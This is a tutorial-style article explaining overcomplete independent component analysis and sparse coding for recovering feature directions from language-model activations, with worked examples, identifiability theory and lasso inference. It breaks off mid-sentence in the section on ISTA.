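# Overcomplete independent component analysis with sparse priors for extracting features from neural activations

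## What does it mean to extract features from activations with ICA?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for unmixing signals. Given measurements that each blend several hidden quantities, it estimates both the quantities and the proportions of the blend. Most of the basic theory dates from the 1990s, and typical applications are brain recordings, sound and images. In overcomplete ICA, there are more hidden quantities than measurements. Algebra alone can't give a unique answer in this case, so the method adds a sparse prior, a probability distribution under which nearly all the hidden quantities are close to zero at any one time. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, are interested in this variant because many of them think a network's activations blend more features than there are neurons, with only a few features active at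 once.

### Activations and feature directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input position, written as a vector x with d entries. In a language model, the input positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, ran several language models over ordinary documents and recorded one million of these vectors per layer, each at a randomly chosen token with its preceding text as context. For each layer of GPT-2 Small, ICA's only input is therefore a table with a million rows and 768 columns.

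A single column of the table need not mean anything. In the residual stream, one could apply an invertible linear transformation to every activation and undo it in the weights that read from the stream. The network would behave identically, but the columns would be completely different. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may run at any angle to the axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the assumption behind this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French, and each feature has one fixed direction. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The strengths can be any function of the text, however nonlinear.

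That is a substantial claim about networks, and we can test it. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was a good approximation of the activations for a single picture of both. The effect held across ten further examples for activations but not for raw pixels, which is encouraging, though ten examples are too few to show that it holds for every feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), finds support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which directions capture some concepts, but lists counterexamples to a strong version, in which they capture all concepts.

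### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, GPT-2 Small could hold only 768 features per layer, which seems few for a model of English. But a network may not need its directions to be exactly perpendicular. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

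Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five feature directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the first direction returns 1.31, with the extra 0.31 coming from the second feature. If all five were present at once, the projections would be useless. When only one is present, the projection onto its direction is 1 and the others are 0.31 or less, so a simple threshold removes the errors.

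Sparsity thus makes superposition workable, and Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, showed that training can produce it. They trained a tiny network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and for large language models superposition remains a hypothesis, with rival explanations for some of its evidence.

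### The model and its unknowns

Put together, feature directions and superposition give the equation that overcomplete ICA starts from:

x = As + noise

The dictionary A is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a candidate feature direction. The vector s holds m coefficients, and s_j is the amount of atom j in this activation. The activation is s_1 times the first atom, plus s_2 times the second, and so on through all m atoms, plus a noise term for whatever the atoms do not explain. The ICA literature calls A the mixing matrix and the coefficients sources. These names go back to the standard illustration of ICA, the cocktail party, where two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records its own weighted sum of the voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings.

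We know only the activations x, not the dictionary A, which is the same for all activations, or the coefficients s, which are different for each one. If we knew A, we could hope to solve for s, and if we knew s, we could estimate A by ordinary regression. Since we know neither, we need an assumption about the coefficients. ICA assumes that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

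Even then, ICA cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the atoms, as Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) explain in *Independent Component Analysis*, which became the standard tutorial. For example, doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves x unchanged. These ambiguities do little harm because a feature is a direction with a strength along it, and researchers usually fix the scale by convention.

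ICA assumes that components are independent, which is doubtful for language. For example, a text in French is more likely than most to mention Paris. But Hyvärinen (2013) reports in a later review, *Independent component analysis*, that ICA methods often estimate the decomposition quite well even when the components are far from independent. He advises users to check whether components correspond to something real instead of testing them for independence.

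### Complete ICA, step by step

The classical version of the method, complete ICA, leaves out the noise and assumes as many atoms as dimensions, so that A is square and has an inverse. Its procedure has three steps.

The first is to centre the data: subtract the average activation, so that every entry of x has mean zero.

The second is whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which the data have variance one in every direction and no correlations. We factor the covariance matrix of the activations as QDQᵀ, where the columns of Q are its eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix D holds its eigenvalues. Multiplying each activation x by V = QD^(-1/2)Qᵀ gives the whitened activation z = Vx, and the dictionary becomes VA. If we scale the coefficients to have variance one, the covariance of z equals (VA)(VA)ᵀ, because independent coefficients are uncorrelated. Whitening made that covariance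 the identity matrix, so VA must be orthogonal, meaning its columns are perpendicular and have length one. The original atoms may lie at any angles to one another, but after whitening only a rotation remains unknown (possibly with a reflection, which only affects signs). For GPT-2 Small, this cuts the number of unknowns in the dictionary from 589,824 to 294,528, so Hyvärinen and Oja are almost exactly right that whitening solves half the problem.

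The third step is to find the rotation by looking for the directions along which the whitened data look least Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent quantities tend towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, so the data look more Gaussian along a direction that mixes several coefficients than along one that isolates a single coefficient.

Excess kurtosis is the oldest yardstick for this. For a quantity y with mean zero and variance one it is

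kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E stands for the average over the data. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is rarely far from zero. Take a coefficient that is 0 in 99 per cent of activations and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chance. Its variance is 1, its average fourth power is 100, and its excess kurtosis is 97. Now take a direction halfway between two such coefficients. Kurtosis adds up over independent terms, each weighted by the fourth power of its share, and the result drops to 48.5. A direction that mixes a hundred of them equally has an excess kurtosis of 0.97, which is hard to tell from a Gaussian in a modest sample. Sparse coefficients thus stand out sharply, provided one looks in precisely the right direction.

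Kurtosis depends on the fourth power, so a few extreme values can determine the result. Many users prefer a contrast function that grows more slowly, most often G(y) = log cosh(y), and measure how far the average of G(y) lies from its value for a Gaussian. For a value of 10, the fourth power is 10,000, while log cosh is about 9.3. For large values, log cosh is almost the same as the absolute value. Hyvärinen's review describes the negative of log cosh as a rough approximation to the logarithm of the coefficients' probability density. On that reading, choosing log cosh means assuming something close to the Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(-|s|/b), even though complete ICA does not explicitly include a sparse prior.

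FastICA, the algorithm in Hyvärinen and Oja's tutorial, carries out the search. It begins with a random direction w of length one, replaces it by

E[z tanh(wᵀz)] − E[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w

rescales the result to length one, and repeats until the direction stops changing. (The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh.) There is no step size to tune, and when the model holds, convergence is very fast. To find many directions at once, one runs many copies and makes them perpendicular to each other after every round, since otherwise they could all settle on the same answer. Stacking the directions as the rows of a matrix W gives the coefficients of any centred activation in one multiplication, s = WVx. The atoms are the columns of the inverse of WV.

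Each component therefore has two directions. A row of WV is the direction used to read the coefficient, and the matching column of the inverse is the atom, the direction that the component adds to the activation. The two coincide only when the atoms are perpendicular. In their work on language models, Liu and Han use the first to see when a component is active and the second to intervene on the network. They tried ICA because, by the argument about Gaussian mixtures, a direction that responds to only a few kinds of token should look less Gaussian than a random direction.

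### Why PCA leaves the rotation open

Principal component analysis (PCA), the more familiar way to find directions in data, picks the direction of largest variance, then the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. It uses only the covariance matrix, which cannot determine the rotation. If z is white and U is any rotation, the covariance of Uz is UUᵀ, which is again the identity. White data has the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot use variance to choose among them.

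Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A covariance matrix has d(d+1)/2 separate entries, but a square dictionary has d² unknowns. The difference, d(d−1)/2, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in d dimensions.

A small example, half of it from Hyvärinen's review, makes the gap visible. Let the data sit on four points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Turn the picture by 45° and the points become the corners of a square. Each coordinate is now +0.71 or −0.71, and knowing one says nothing about the other. The covariance matrix is the same before and after the turn, so PCA has no grounds for preferring either. Excess kurtosis does differ. Scaled to variance one, the coordinates have −1 before the turn and −2 after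 it. (Both are negative because these coordinates are the opposite of sparse. For general use ICA takes the absolute value.)

Even ICA fails when the coefficients are Gaussian, because the density of white Gaussian data depends only on the distance from the origin, so the data look the same from every angle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this problem back to factor analysis, an older relative of ICA, where statisticians called it the indeterminacy of factor rotation. Non-Gaussian coefficients remove this indeterminacy, and complete ICA works with at most one Gaussian coefficient.

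### Why complete ICA stops at d components

FastICA looks for perpendicular directions in the whitened space, which has d dimensions, so it can find at most d of them. In practice people often find fewer, because they drop directions of very small variance during whitening. Asking a complete ICA algorithm for more outputs does not help, because the surplus outputs drop out, as Olshausen (1996) notes in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) name this cap on the number of directions as one of two limits that ICA shares with PCA. The other is that neither method models noise separately from signal.

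Complete ICA has this limit whichever algorithm is used, because it computes the coefficients with a linear map, the inverse of A, and a dictionary with more columns than rows has no inverse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two sparse features share a single dimension. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features become, whereas a readout with a simple threshold approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. So when m exceeds d, computing the coefficients is a nonlinear problem in its own right.

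An example with three atoms in the plane shows the difficulty, and the later sections come back to it. Let d = 2 and m = 3, with atoms

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1), a3 = (0.6, 0.8)

All three vectors have length one. The first two are perpendicular, while a3 has a cosine of 0.6 with a1 and 0.8 with a2. Suppose a network produces the activation x = (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 times a3. The true coefficients are (0, 0, 2), so only the third feature is present, at strength 2.

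Someone who sees only x cannot tell directly which features are active. Projecting x onto the three atoms gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so two absent features appear to be strongly present. A dictionary with just a1 and a2 would have an inverse, and would reconstruct x exactly with coefficients 1.2 and 1.6. With all three atoms available, x can be described exactly by the third atom alone, by a1 and a2 together, or by infinitely many blends of these two descriptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a similar picture, with three colours in two dimensions. Overcomplete ICA uses a sparse prior to choose between the descriptions, since they all fit x equally well.

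### From image patches to language models

The idea of learning an overcomplete dictionary predates the interest in language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs. They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, and one of the penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values. The learned patterns were small, oriented and edge-like. Olshausen's memo of the same year linked this work to ICA. It showed that, with additive Gaussian noise and a prior under which the coefficients are independent, sparse coding and Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski's ICA algorithm address the same maximum-likelihood problem with different simplifications. Bell and Sejnowski assumed a square dictionary and no noise, while Olshausen and Field allowed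 more patterns than input dimensions, which required an approximation.

Overcomplete ICA in the sense used here dates from two papers by Lewicki and Sejnowski. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (1997) puts a Laplace prior on the coefficients of an overcomplete dictionary and presents the result as a generalisation of ICA that can separate more sources than there are recordings. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000) gives the full treatment.

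Work on language began with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. According to Klindt and colleagues' history, Timo Honkela and colleagues applied ICA to these vectors in the 2000s and found interpretable components. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding instead, and tested it by asking people to pick the odd word out of a group that supposedly shared a feature. People picked correctly 57 per cent of the time with the raw vectors and 71 per cent with the sparse ones. By 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied sparse coding to the activations of layers in BERT, a language model from Google, rather than to a fixed vector for each word.

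The toy models of 2022 gave this line of work a new motive. If features outnumber dimensions, then methods that return at most d directions must miss some of them, a point made in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that computes the coefficients in one step and rebuilds the activation from a learned dictionary. Leaving out some constant offsets, training minimises

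E[ ‖x − Aŝ‖² + λ Σ|ŝ_j| ], with ŝ = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

over the dictionary A, the encoder weights W_enc and the offsets b. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and λ sets the price of using coefficients. The atoms have to keep length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and stretching the atoms to match. On artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, the SAE found the true directions, rather to the researchers' surprise. On a small language model the results looked different enough that they asked for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

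SAEs spread quickly anyway. Anthropic published results on a small transformer in 2023 and on a large language model in 2024, by which time dictionaries had grown to millions of atoms and took a lot of computing power to train. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They returned to complete ICA in 2026, with at most d components per layer, because they wanted a first look at a model that required less computation. The evidence on language models is therefore mostly about SAEs and complete ICA. Researchers have tested overcomplete ICA, with a stated prior and more atoms than dimensions, mainly on synthetic data, images and sound.

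## Can more features than dimensions be recovered?

In the three-atom example, both the dictionary A and the coefficients s were unknown. For a square dictionary, determining A also determines s. With more atoms than dimensions, a large collection of activations can determine A completely, but a single activation can still leave its s undetermined even when A is known.

### Why knowing the dictionary is not enough

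Take the atoms a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8) again. Since 0.6 a1 + 0.8 a2 = a3, the vector n = (0.6, 0.8, −1) satisfies An = 0. For any number t, therefore,

A(s + tn) = As

If the true coefficients are (0, 0, 2), setting t = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8, 1) and t = 2 gives (1.2, 1.6, 0). All three coefficient vectors produce the activation (1.2, 1.6). The vectors that A sends to zero form its null space, which has at least m − d dimensions. The null space is a line in this example, but it has at least 768 dimensions for a dictionary with twice as many atoms as GPT-2 Small has dimensions. More data cannot help recover s, because each activation has its own s. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that one can no longer recover the sources in the overcomplete case, though one may still recover the mixing matrix.

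Of all the descriptions of (1.2, 1.6), a sparse prior favors (0, 0, 2), which is the only one that uses a single atom and also has the smallest sum of absolute values. This choice can be wrong, because the prior would still favor (0, 0, 2) if the network had actually activated the first two features, at 1.2 and 1.6.

The guess is safe when the atoms overlap little and few are active. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) recounts the standard result that if the coherence is M and at most 1/(2M) atoms are active, the sparse description is unique and a linear programme finds it. A coherence of 0.1 allows five active atoms. Our three atoms have a coherence of 0.8, so the bound does not cover even one active atom. Checking directly, we find that an activation made from one atom has no other one-atom description, but almost every point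 in the plane has three different two-atom descriptions.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A scatter plot of the activations shows why the dictionary is easier to recover. If the coefficients in the example are usually zero, many activations contain just one feature, and these lie along three lines through the origin. Each line gives the direction of one atom, and a plane has room for many more than three lines.

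Pierre Comon proved in 1994 the rule for complete ICA that at most one coefficient can be Gaussian. If A is square and invertible and the coefficients are independent and not constant, the data determine A, up to order, sign and scale, if and only if this rule holds. For the overcomplete case, Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen showed in 2004 that if no coefficient is Gaussian, the data determine A if and only if no two atoms are collinear (multiples of each other). This result puts no upper limit on m. If two or more coefficients are Gaussian, the data do not determine A, just as with a square dictionary.

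That left dictionaries with exactly one Gaussian coefficient, which Wang and Seigal have now settled. The case is of practical interest because a Gaussian coefficient can stand for noise. Their condition uses the matrices a_j a_jᵀ, one for each atom. Such a matrix is symmetric and has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Provided no two atoms are collinear, A is identifiable if and only if

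no combination of a_1a_1ᵀ, …, a_ma_mᵀ equals bbᵀ for a real vector b, unless b is a multiple of an atom

Here "identifiable" means that the data determine A for every choice of independent coefficients with at most one Gaussian among them.

These matrices appear because a Gaussian has no structure beyond its variance. Higher-order statistics can identify the atoms with non-Gaussian coefficients but not the atom with the Gaussian coefficient, which has to be found from the covariance matrix. When the coefficients are independent, the covariance matrix is the sum of the matrices a_j a_jᵀ, each weighted by the variance of s_j. If it can also be written as such a sum with another rank-one matrix bbᵀ in place of the Gaussian atom's matrix, the covariance can't distinguish b from that atom.

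The three-atom dictionary fails the test. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries, so the three matrices a_j a_jᵀ generate all of them, including every bbᵀ. For b = (1, 1), for example,

bbᵀ = 0.25 a1a1ᵀ − 0.33 a2a2ᵀ + 2.08 a3a3ᵀ

A model with a Gaussian coefficient on a3 can therefore produce exactly the same activations as one with a Gaussian coefficient on (1, 1), if we take some Gaussian variance away from the first coefficient and give some to the second. This exchange is possible only if the first coefficient has a Gaussian part that we can remove. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) calls a variable Gaussian-free if it has no such part. A coefficient that is exactly zero in most activations is Gaussian-free, because a variable with an independent Gaussian part is exactly zero with probability zero. If all the other coefficients are Gaussian-free,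 the exchange is impossible and the ambiguity disappears. The ambiguity still matters for coefficients that stay near zero without reaching it.

Wang and Seigal also work out how many atoms a typical dictionary can have. If the atoms are in general position, as randomly chosen atoms almost surely are, A is identifiable when

m ≤ d(d − 1)/2

and not identifiable when m exceeds this number by two or more. At exactly one more, the answer depends on d, and sometimes on the particular atoms. (Two atoms in two dimensions and four in three dimensions also work, as exceptions.) Counting dimensions makes the formula plausible. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. The a_j a_jᵀ generate a subspace of m dimensions, and the matrices bbᵀ form a curved surface of d dimensions. Typically the two have no unwanted meeting points as long as m + d is at most d(d + 1)/2.

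In four dimensions, the limit for identifiability is six atoms. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, it is 294,528 atoms, or about 383 per dimension, which is high enough for superposition on the scale most researchers have in mind. Special arrangements of atoms are a bigger concern, because any three atoms in a common plane violate the condition, however large d is. The pentagon from the toy models, with five features in a plane, is one such arrangement.

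Wang and Seigal tested the limit by giving an algorithm exact statistics for synthetic dictionaries with d from 6 to 9. Errors were low up to the predicted number of atoms and rose beyond it. They then split a set of 800,000 image patches, each 7 × 7 pixels, into two halves and estimated 114 atoms from each half. The two sets of atoms looked alike, and the atoms for the Gaussian coefficient had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not prove that the atoms are the true causes of the images. Identifiability also does not guarantee that training will reach the same dictionary from every random start, and SAEs often reach different ones.

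### From cumulants to an algorithm

Most algorithms for overcomplete ICA without a sparse prior use cumulants, the coefficients of tⁿ/n! in the power series of log E[exp(tx)]. The second cumulant is the variance, and for a variable with mean zero and variance one, the fourth is the excess kurtosis. When independent variables are added, their cumulants add too, and a Gaussian's cumulants above the second are all zero. The fourth cumulants of an activation form an array with d⁴ entries, which is a weighted sum of one simple term per atom. Decomposing the array into these terms recovers the atoms. For GPT-2 Small, however, the array would have about 348 billion entries before allowing for symmetry.

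Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, avoid this array. Their algorithm, OverICA, picks a random vector t, weights each activation by exp(tᵀx), and computes the covariance matrix of the weighted data. The result is the matrix of second derivatives of log E[exp(tᵀx)], and for independent coefficients it equals

C(t) = Σ ω_j(t) a_j a_jᵀ

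where the number ω_j(t) depends on t and on the distribution of s_j. At t = 0 this is the ordinary covariance. Each new t mixes the same matrices a_j a_jᵀ in different proportions, so somewhat more than m choices of t are enough to find the whole space W that they generate.

The remaining task is to find the rank-one matrices inside W. OverICA does this with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. For a chosen matrix G, it solves

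maximise trace(GB) over B in W, with trace(B) = 1 and no negative eigenvalues

The allowed matrices form a convex set, and if the matrices a_j a_jᵀ are linearly independent, each one is a corner of that set. If a linear objective has a unique maximum over the set, the maximum is at a corner. If the set has no other corners, the solution is therefore some a_j a_jᵀ, and its leading eigenvector is an atom. To find the remaining atoms, the algorithm repeats the search with many different G, keeps the solutions that form tight clusters, and then excludes the atoms already found. The algorithm does not estimate the coefficients.

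With too many atoms, the set gains false corners. In the three-atom example, W contains every symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, so any direction in the plane gives a corner and the programme just returns the leading eigenvector of G. In simulations with d from 10 to 50, Podosinnikova and colleagues found that the programme succeeded when m was below about d²/4, roughly half of what Wang and Seigal's condition allows. They conjectured that this is the true limit, but for random atoms they could prove success only for m below about 2d log d. At d = 768, these bounds are about 147,000 and 10,200.

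Podosinnikova and colleagues related their conjecture to ellipsoid fitting, the problem of when an ellipsoid centred on the origin can pass through a set of random points. In *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting*, Koehler and Sohn (2026) proved that for Gaussian points the limit on the number of points is indeed d²/4. This makes the ICA conjecture more credible but doesn't prove it, because ellipsoid fitting requires a quadratic form to equal 1 at every point, whereas the condition for OverICA requires values that differ from atom to atom.

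The practical tests used low-dimensional data. With d = 15, m = 30 and up to 210,000 samples, OverICA was slightly more accurate than competing cumulant methods, but the coefficients in this test were uniformly distributed rather than sparse. On 6.76 million image patches with d = 49, OverICA estimated 150 atoms in about two hours on a laptop, a problem too large for the competing methods. Nobody has shown that OverICA works at the width of a language model. Heavy tails add a further difficulty because a few activations can dominate the exponential weights. For coefficients with a Laplace distribution, the average of exp(tᵀx) is finite only when t is small.

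### What sparse dictionary learning assumes instead

Provable methods for sparse dictionary learning replace most of the independence assumption with the assumptions that atoms have low coherence, meaning they are nearly orthogonal to one another, and that few are active at once. Arora and colleagues observe that two activations with no active atom in common then have a small inner product, so a large inner product indicates a shared atom. Their algorithm links pairs with large inner products and searches the resulting graph for overlapping clusters, each containing the activations in which one atom is active. The direction of largest variance within a cluster approximates that atom, and further rounds refine the estimate.

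The guarantee requires a coherence of at most μ/√d and roughly no more than c√d/(μ log d) active atoms, where c is a small constant. With d = 768 and μ = 1, this limit is about 4c. An activation with dozens of active features would be far outside the guarantee, though the algorithm might still work.

In exchange, features may occur together more often than they would by chance. According to Arora and colleagues, ICA algorithms for the overcomplete case need four-wise independence, meaning the probability that four given atoms are all active must equal the product of their separate probabilities. The simplest version of their theorem only requires the probability that three given atoms are all active to be at most a constant times the product of their separate probabilities. The features for French and Paris could then appear together several times more often than if they were independent.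 But the theorem requires the values of the active coefficients to be independent with mean zero, which rules out features that are never negative. Another of their theorems drops this requirement but allows only about d^(1/4) active atoms.

*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) uses a similar method with stronger assumptions. It assumes that each activation selects its atoms uniformly at random, which rules out features that tend to occur together. The number of active atoms can again grow only like d^(1/4). The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to m, compared with m² for Arora and colleagues. But some error remains however many samples there are, and the proof of exact recovery covers only coefficients of −1, 0 and 1.

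ICA also does not need full independence, at least in the complete case. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that pairwise mean independence is enough and that no weaker condition is. Under this condition, knowing one coefficient does not change the expected value of another. Two features that often occur together satisfy it if their signs are random, because the expected value stays at zero. In their simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

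### Finite samples and noise

Identifiability theorems assume that we know the distribution of the activations exactly, as if we had infinitely many observations. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that identifiable features can still take a very large number of observations to estimate. In its example, ten atoms lie in a plane, spaced 18° apart. The number of atoms, their spacing and length, and the distribution of the coefficients, which have an excess kurtosis of 4, are all known, so the estimator only has to find the rotation of the whole arrangement. The exact distribution of the activations determines this rotation up to multiples of 18°, but estimating it to within 4.5° with a 75 per cent chance of success takes at least 60 million observations.

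The symmetry of the arrangement causes this difficulty. An excess kurtosis of 0.6 makes the data visibly non-Gaussian, but it is the same in every direction, so it cannot help a search for the least Gaussian direction. With ten atoms, every cumulant below the twentieth order is the same at every rotation. As the number of atoms grows, each additional atom eventually multiplies the required sample size by a factor between about 4.6 and 10.7.

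This is close to a worst case, and Xiao and colleagues do not extend the result to dictionaries in general. If the spacing is known and uneven enough, even the ordinary covariance can determine the rotation. But symmetric arrangements occur in networks. The pentagon from the toy models consists of five lines 36° apart, the same geometry with half as many atoms.

Sparse dictionary learning needs less data. For 1,536 atoms with four active at a time, Arora and colleagues' formula for noiseless data gives about 1.3 million activations, leaving out an unknown constant. Liu and Han's million activations per layer would be in the right range if language models met the formula's assumptions.

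The dictionary can remain identifiable under Gaussian noise. As Forré explains, the noise can be treated as a set of extra atoms with Gaussian coefficients. There will usually be several of these, and the data cannot determine their directions, but by a theorem that Wang and Seigal use in their proof, the atoms with non-Gaussian coefficients remain unique. Noise makes them harder to estimate, though. Each time the permitted error is halved, Arora and colleagues' algorithm needs a fixed number of extra samples if there is no noise, but four times as many samples in total if there is Gaussian noise.

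## How are the coefficients of one activation inferred?

Suppose we know the dictionary A and want the coefficients of a single activation x. The activation alone does not determine them, so we need two assumptions, one about the noise and one about the coefficients.

### From a Laplace prior to an L1 penalty

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, start from Bayes' rule:

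p(s | x, A) ∝ p(x | A, s) p(s)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the coefficients once we have seen the activation. If every entry of the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the first factor on the right is proportional to exp(−‖x − As‖²/2σ²). If the coefficients are independent and each has a Laplace prior with scale b, the second is proportional to exp(−Σ|s_j|/b). The MAP estimate maximises the product, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm:

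‖x − As‖²/2σ² + Σ|s_j|/b

Multiplying by σ² does not move the minimum and leaves a single constant, λ = σ²/b. The problem becomes

minimise ½‖x − As‖² + λ Σ|s_j|

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of s. Statisticians call this problem the lasso, and signal processing researchers call it basis pursuit denoising. A large λ means we expect strong noise or small coefficients. The SAE objective earlier has no ½, so the same λ has half the effect there. The lasso objective is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

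As the noise shrinks to nothing, so does λ, and a perfect reconstruction becomes compulsory:

minimise Σ|s_j| subject to As = x

This problem can be rewritten as a linear programme by setting s_j = p_j − q_j for each coefficient, with p_j and q_j non-negative, and minimising the sum of all the p_j and q_j. Both the objective and the constraints are then linear. At the minimum, at least one of each pair is zero, so the sum equals the L1 norm of the coefficients.

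This linear programme always has a solution at a corner of the allowed region, where at most d coefficients are non-zero. Lewicki and Sejnowski describe this as the prior in effect selecting a complete basis from the overcomplete one. The selection changes from one activation to the next, so the coefficients are a nonlinear function of x even though the model is linear. For GPT-2 Small the limit is 768 non-zero coefficients, which is hardly sparse. A much sparser solution is possible only if the activation itself is a combination of far fewer basis vectors.

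### The three-atom example, solved

In the running example, a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1), a3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 times a3. Here are four candidate answers:

| Candidate | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Sum of squares | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the atoms | (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) | (2.4, 3.2) | 8 | 4.8 |
| Minimum-norm solution | (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.4 |
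| a1 and a2 only | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 2.8 |
| a3 only | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 4 | 2 |

The dot products count the same content more than once, and their reconstruction is twice as long as x. The minimum-norm solution reconstructs x exactly, with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Multiplying x by a fixed matrix, the pseudoinverse of A, gives this solution, as does a Gaussian prior when there is no noise. But squaring penalizes one large coefficient more than several moderate ones, so the solution spreads the activation over all three atoms. Lewicki and Sejnowski found the same effect in a short segment of speech with 128 atoms in 64 dimensions, where a Gaussian prior needed many more sizeable coefficients than a Laplace prior.

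Every exact answer has the form (0.6t, 0.8t, 2 − t). Its L1 norm is 2 + 0.4t for t between 0 and 2, and rises more steeply as t moves outside that range in either direction. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, so (0, 0, 2) solves the linear programme.

Now allow for noise and set λ = 0.2, for example with σ² = 0.1 and b = 0.5. The MAP estimate is (0, 0, 1.8). We can check this with the optimality conditions, which Tao, Boley and Zhang (2015), in *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem*, state for the same objective. Let r = x − As be the residual, the part of the activation that the atoms leave unexplained. Then s is optimal exactly when, for every atom,

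a_jᵀr = λ sign(s_j) if s_j is not zero, and |a_jᵀr| ≤ λ if s_j is zero

As s_j grows, the squared-error term falls at rate a_jᵀr and the penalty rises at rate λ. The two rates must be equal for an active coefficient, while for an inactive one the error must fall no faster than the penalty rises. Here r = 0.2 a3 = (0.12, 0.16), and its dot products with the atoms are 0.12, 0.16 and 0.2. The third equals λ and the other two are smaller, so all three conditions hold.

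Before a3 enters the reconstruction, the dot products for a1 and a2 are 1.2 and 1.6, far above λ. Once a3 is in use, they drop to 0.12 and 0.16, which is below λ, so a1 and a2 are left out. This effect is called explaining away. If a3 were missing from the dictionary, the same activation would give a1 and a2 coefficients of 1.0 and 1.4. An atom's coefficient therefore depends on the whole dictionary, unlike its dot product with the activation.

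Explaining away can also hide features that are present. With this dictionary, it does so whenever the first two features occur together with positive coefficients. If both have strength 1, for example, the linear programme returns (0.25, 0, 1.25) instead of the true coefficients (1, 1, 0), because its solution has the smaller L1 norm, 1.5 compared with 2.

The answer of 1.8 is also too small, since the true coefficient is 2. In Olshausen's geometric description, the likelihood forms a ridge along the exact solutions and the prior peaks at the origin, so their product is largest at a point off the ridge, towards the origin. If only one atom is active, its coefficient shrinks by exactly λ, however large it is, because the slope of the absolute value doesn't depend on the coefficient's size. If two atoms with cosine c are active and their coefficients have the same sign, each coefficient shrinks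 by λ/(1 + c). A common remedy is to keep the selected atoms and refit their coefficients by least squares, which restores the 2 here but cannot recover a feature that was too weak to be selected.

### ISTA and FISTA

If the atoms were perpendicular, we could find each coefficient separately. With u as the dot product of x with the atom, the solution would be

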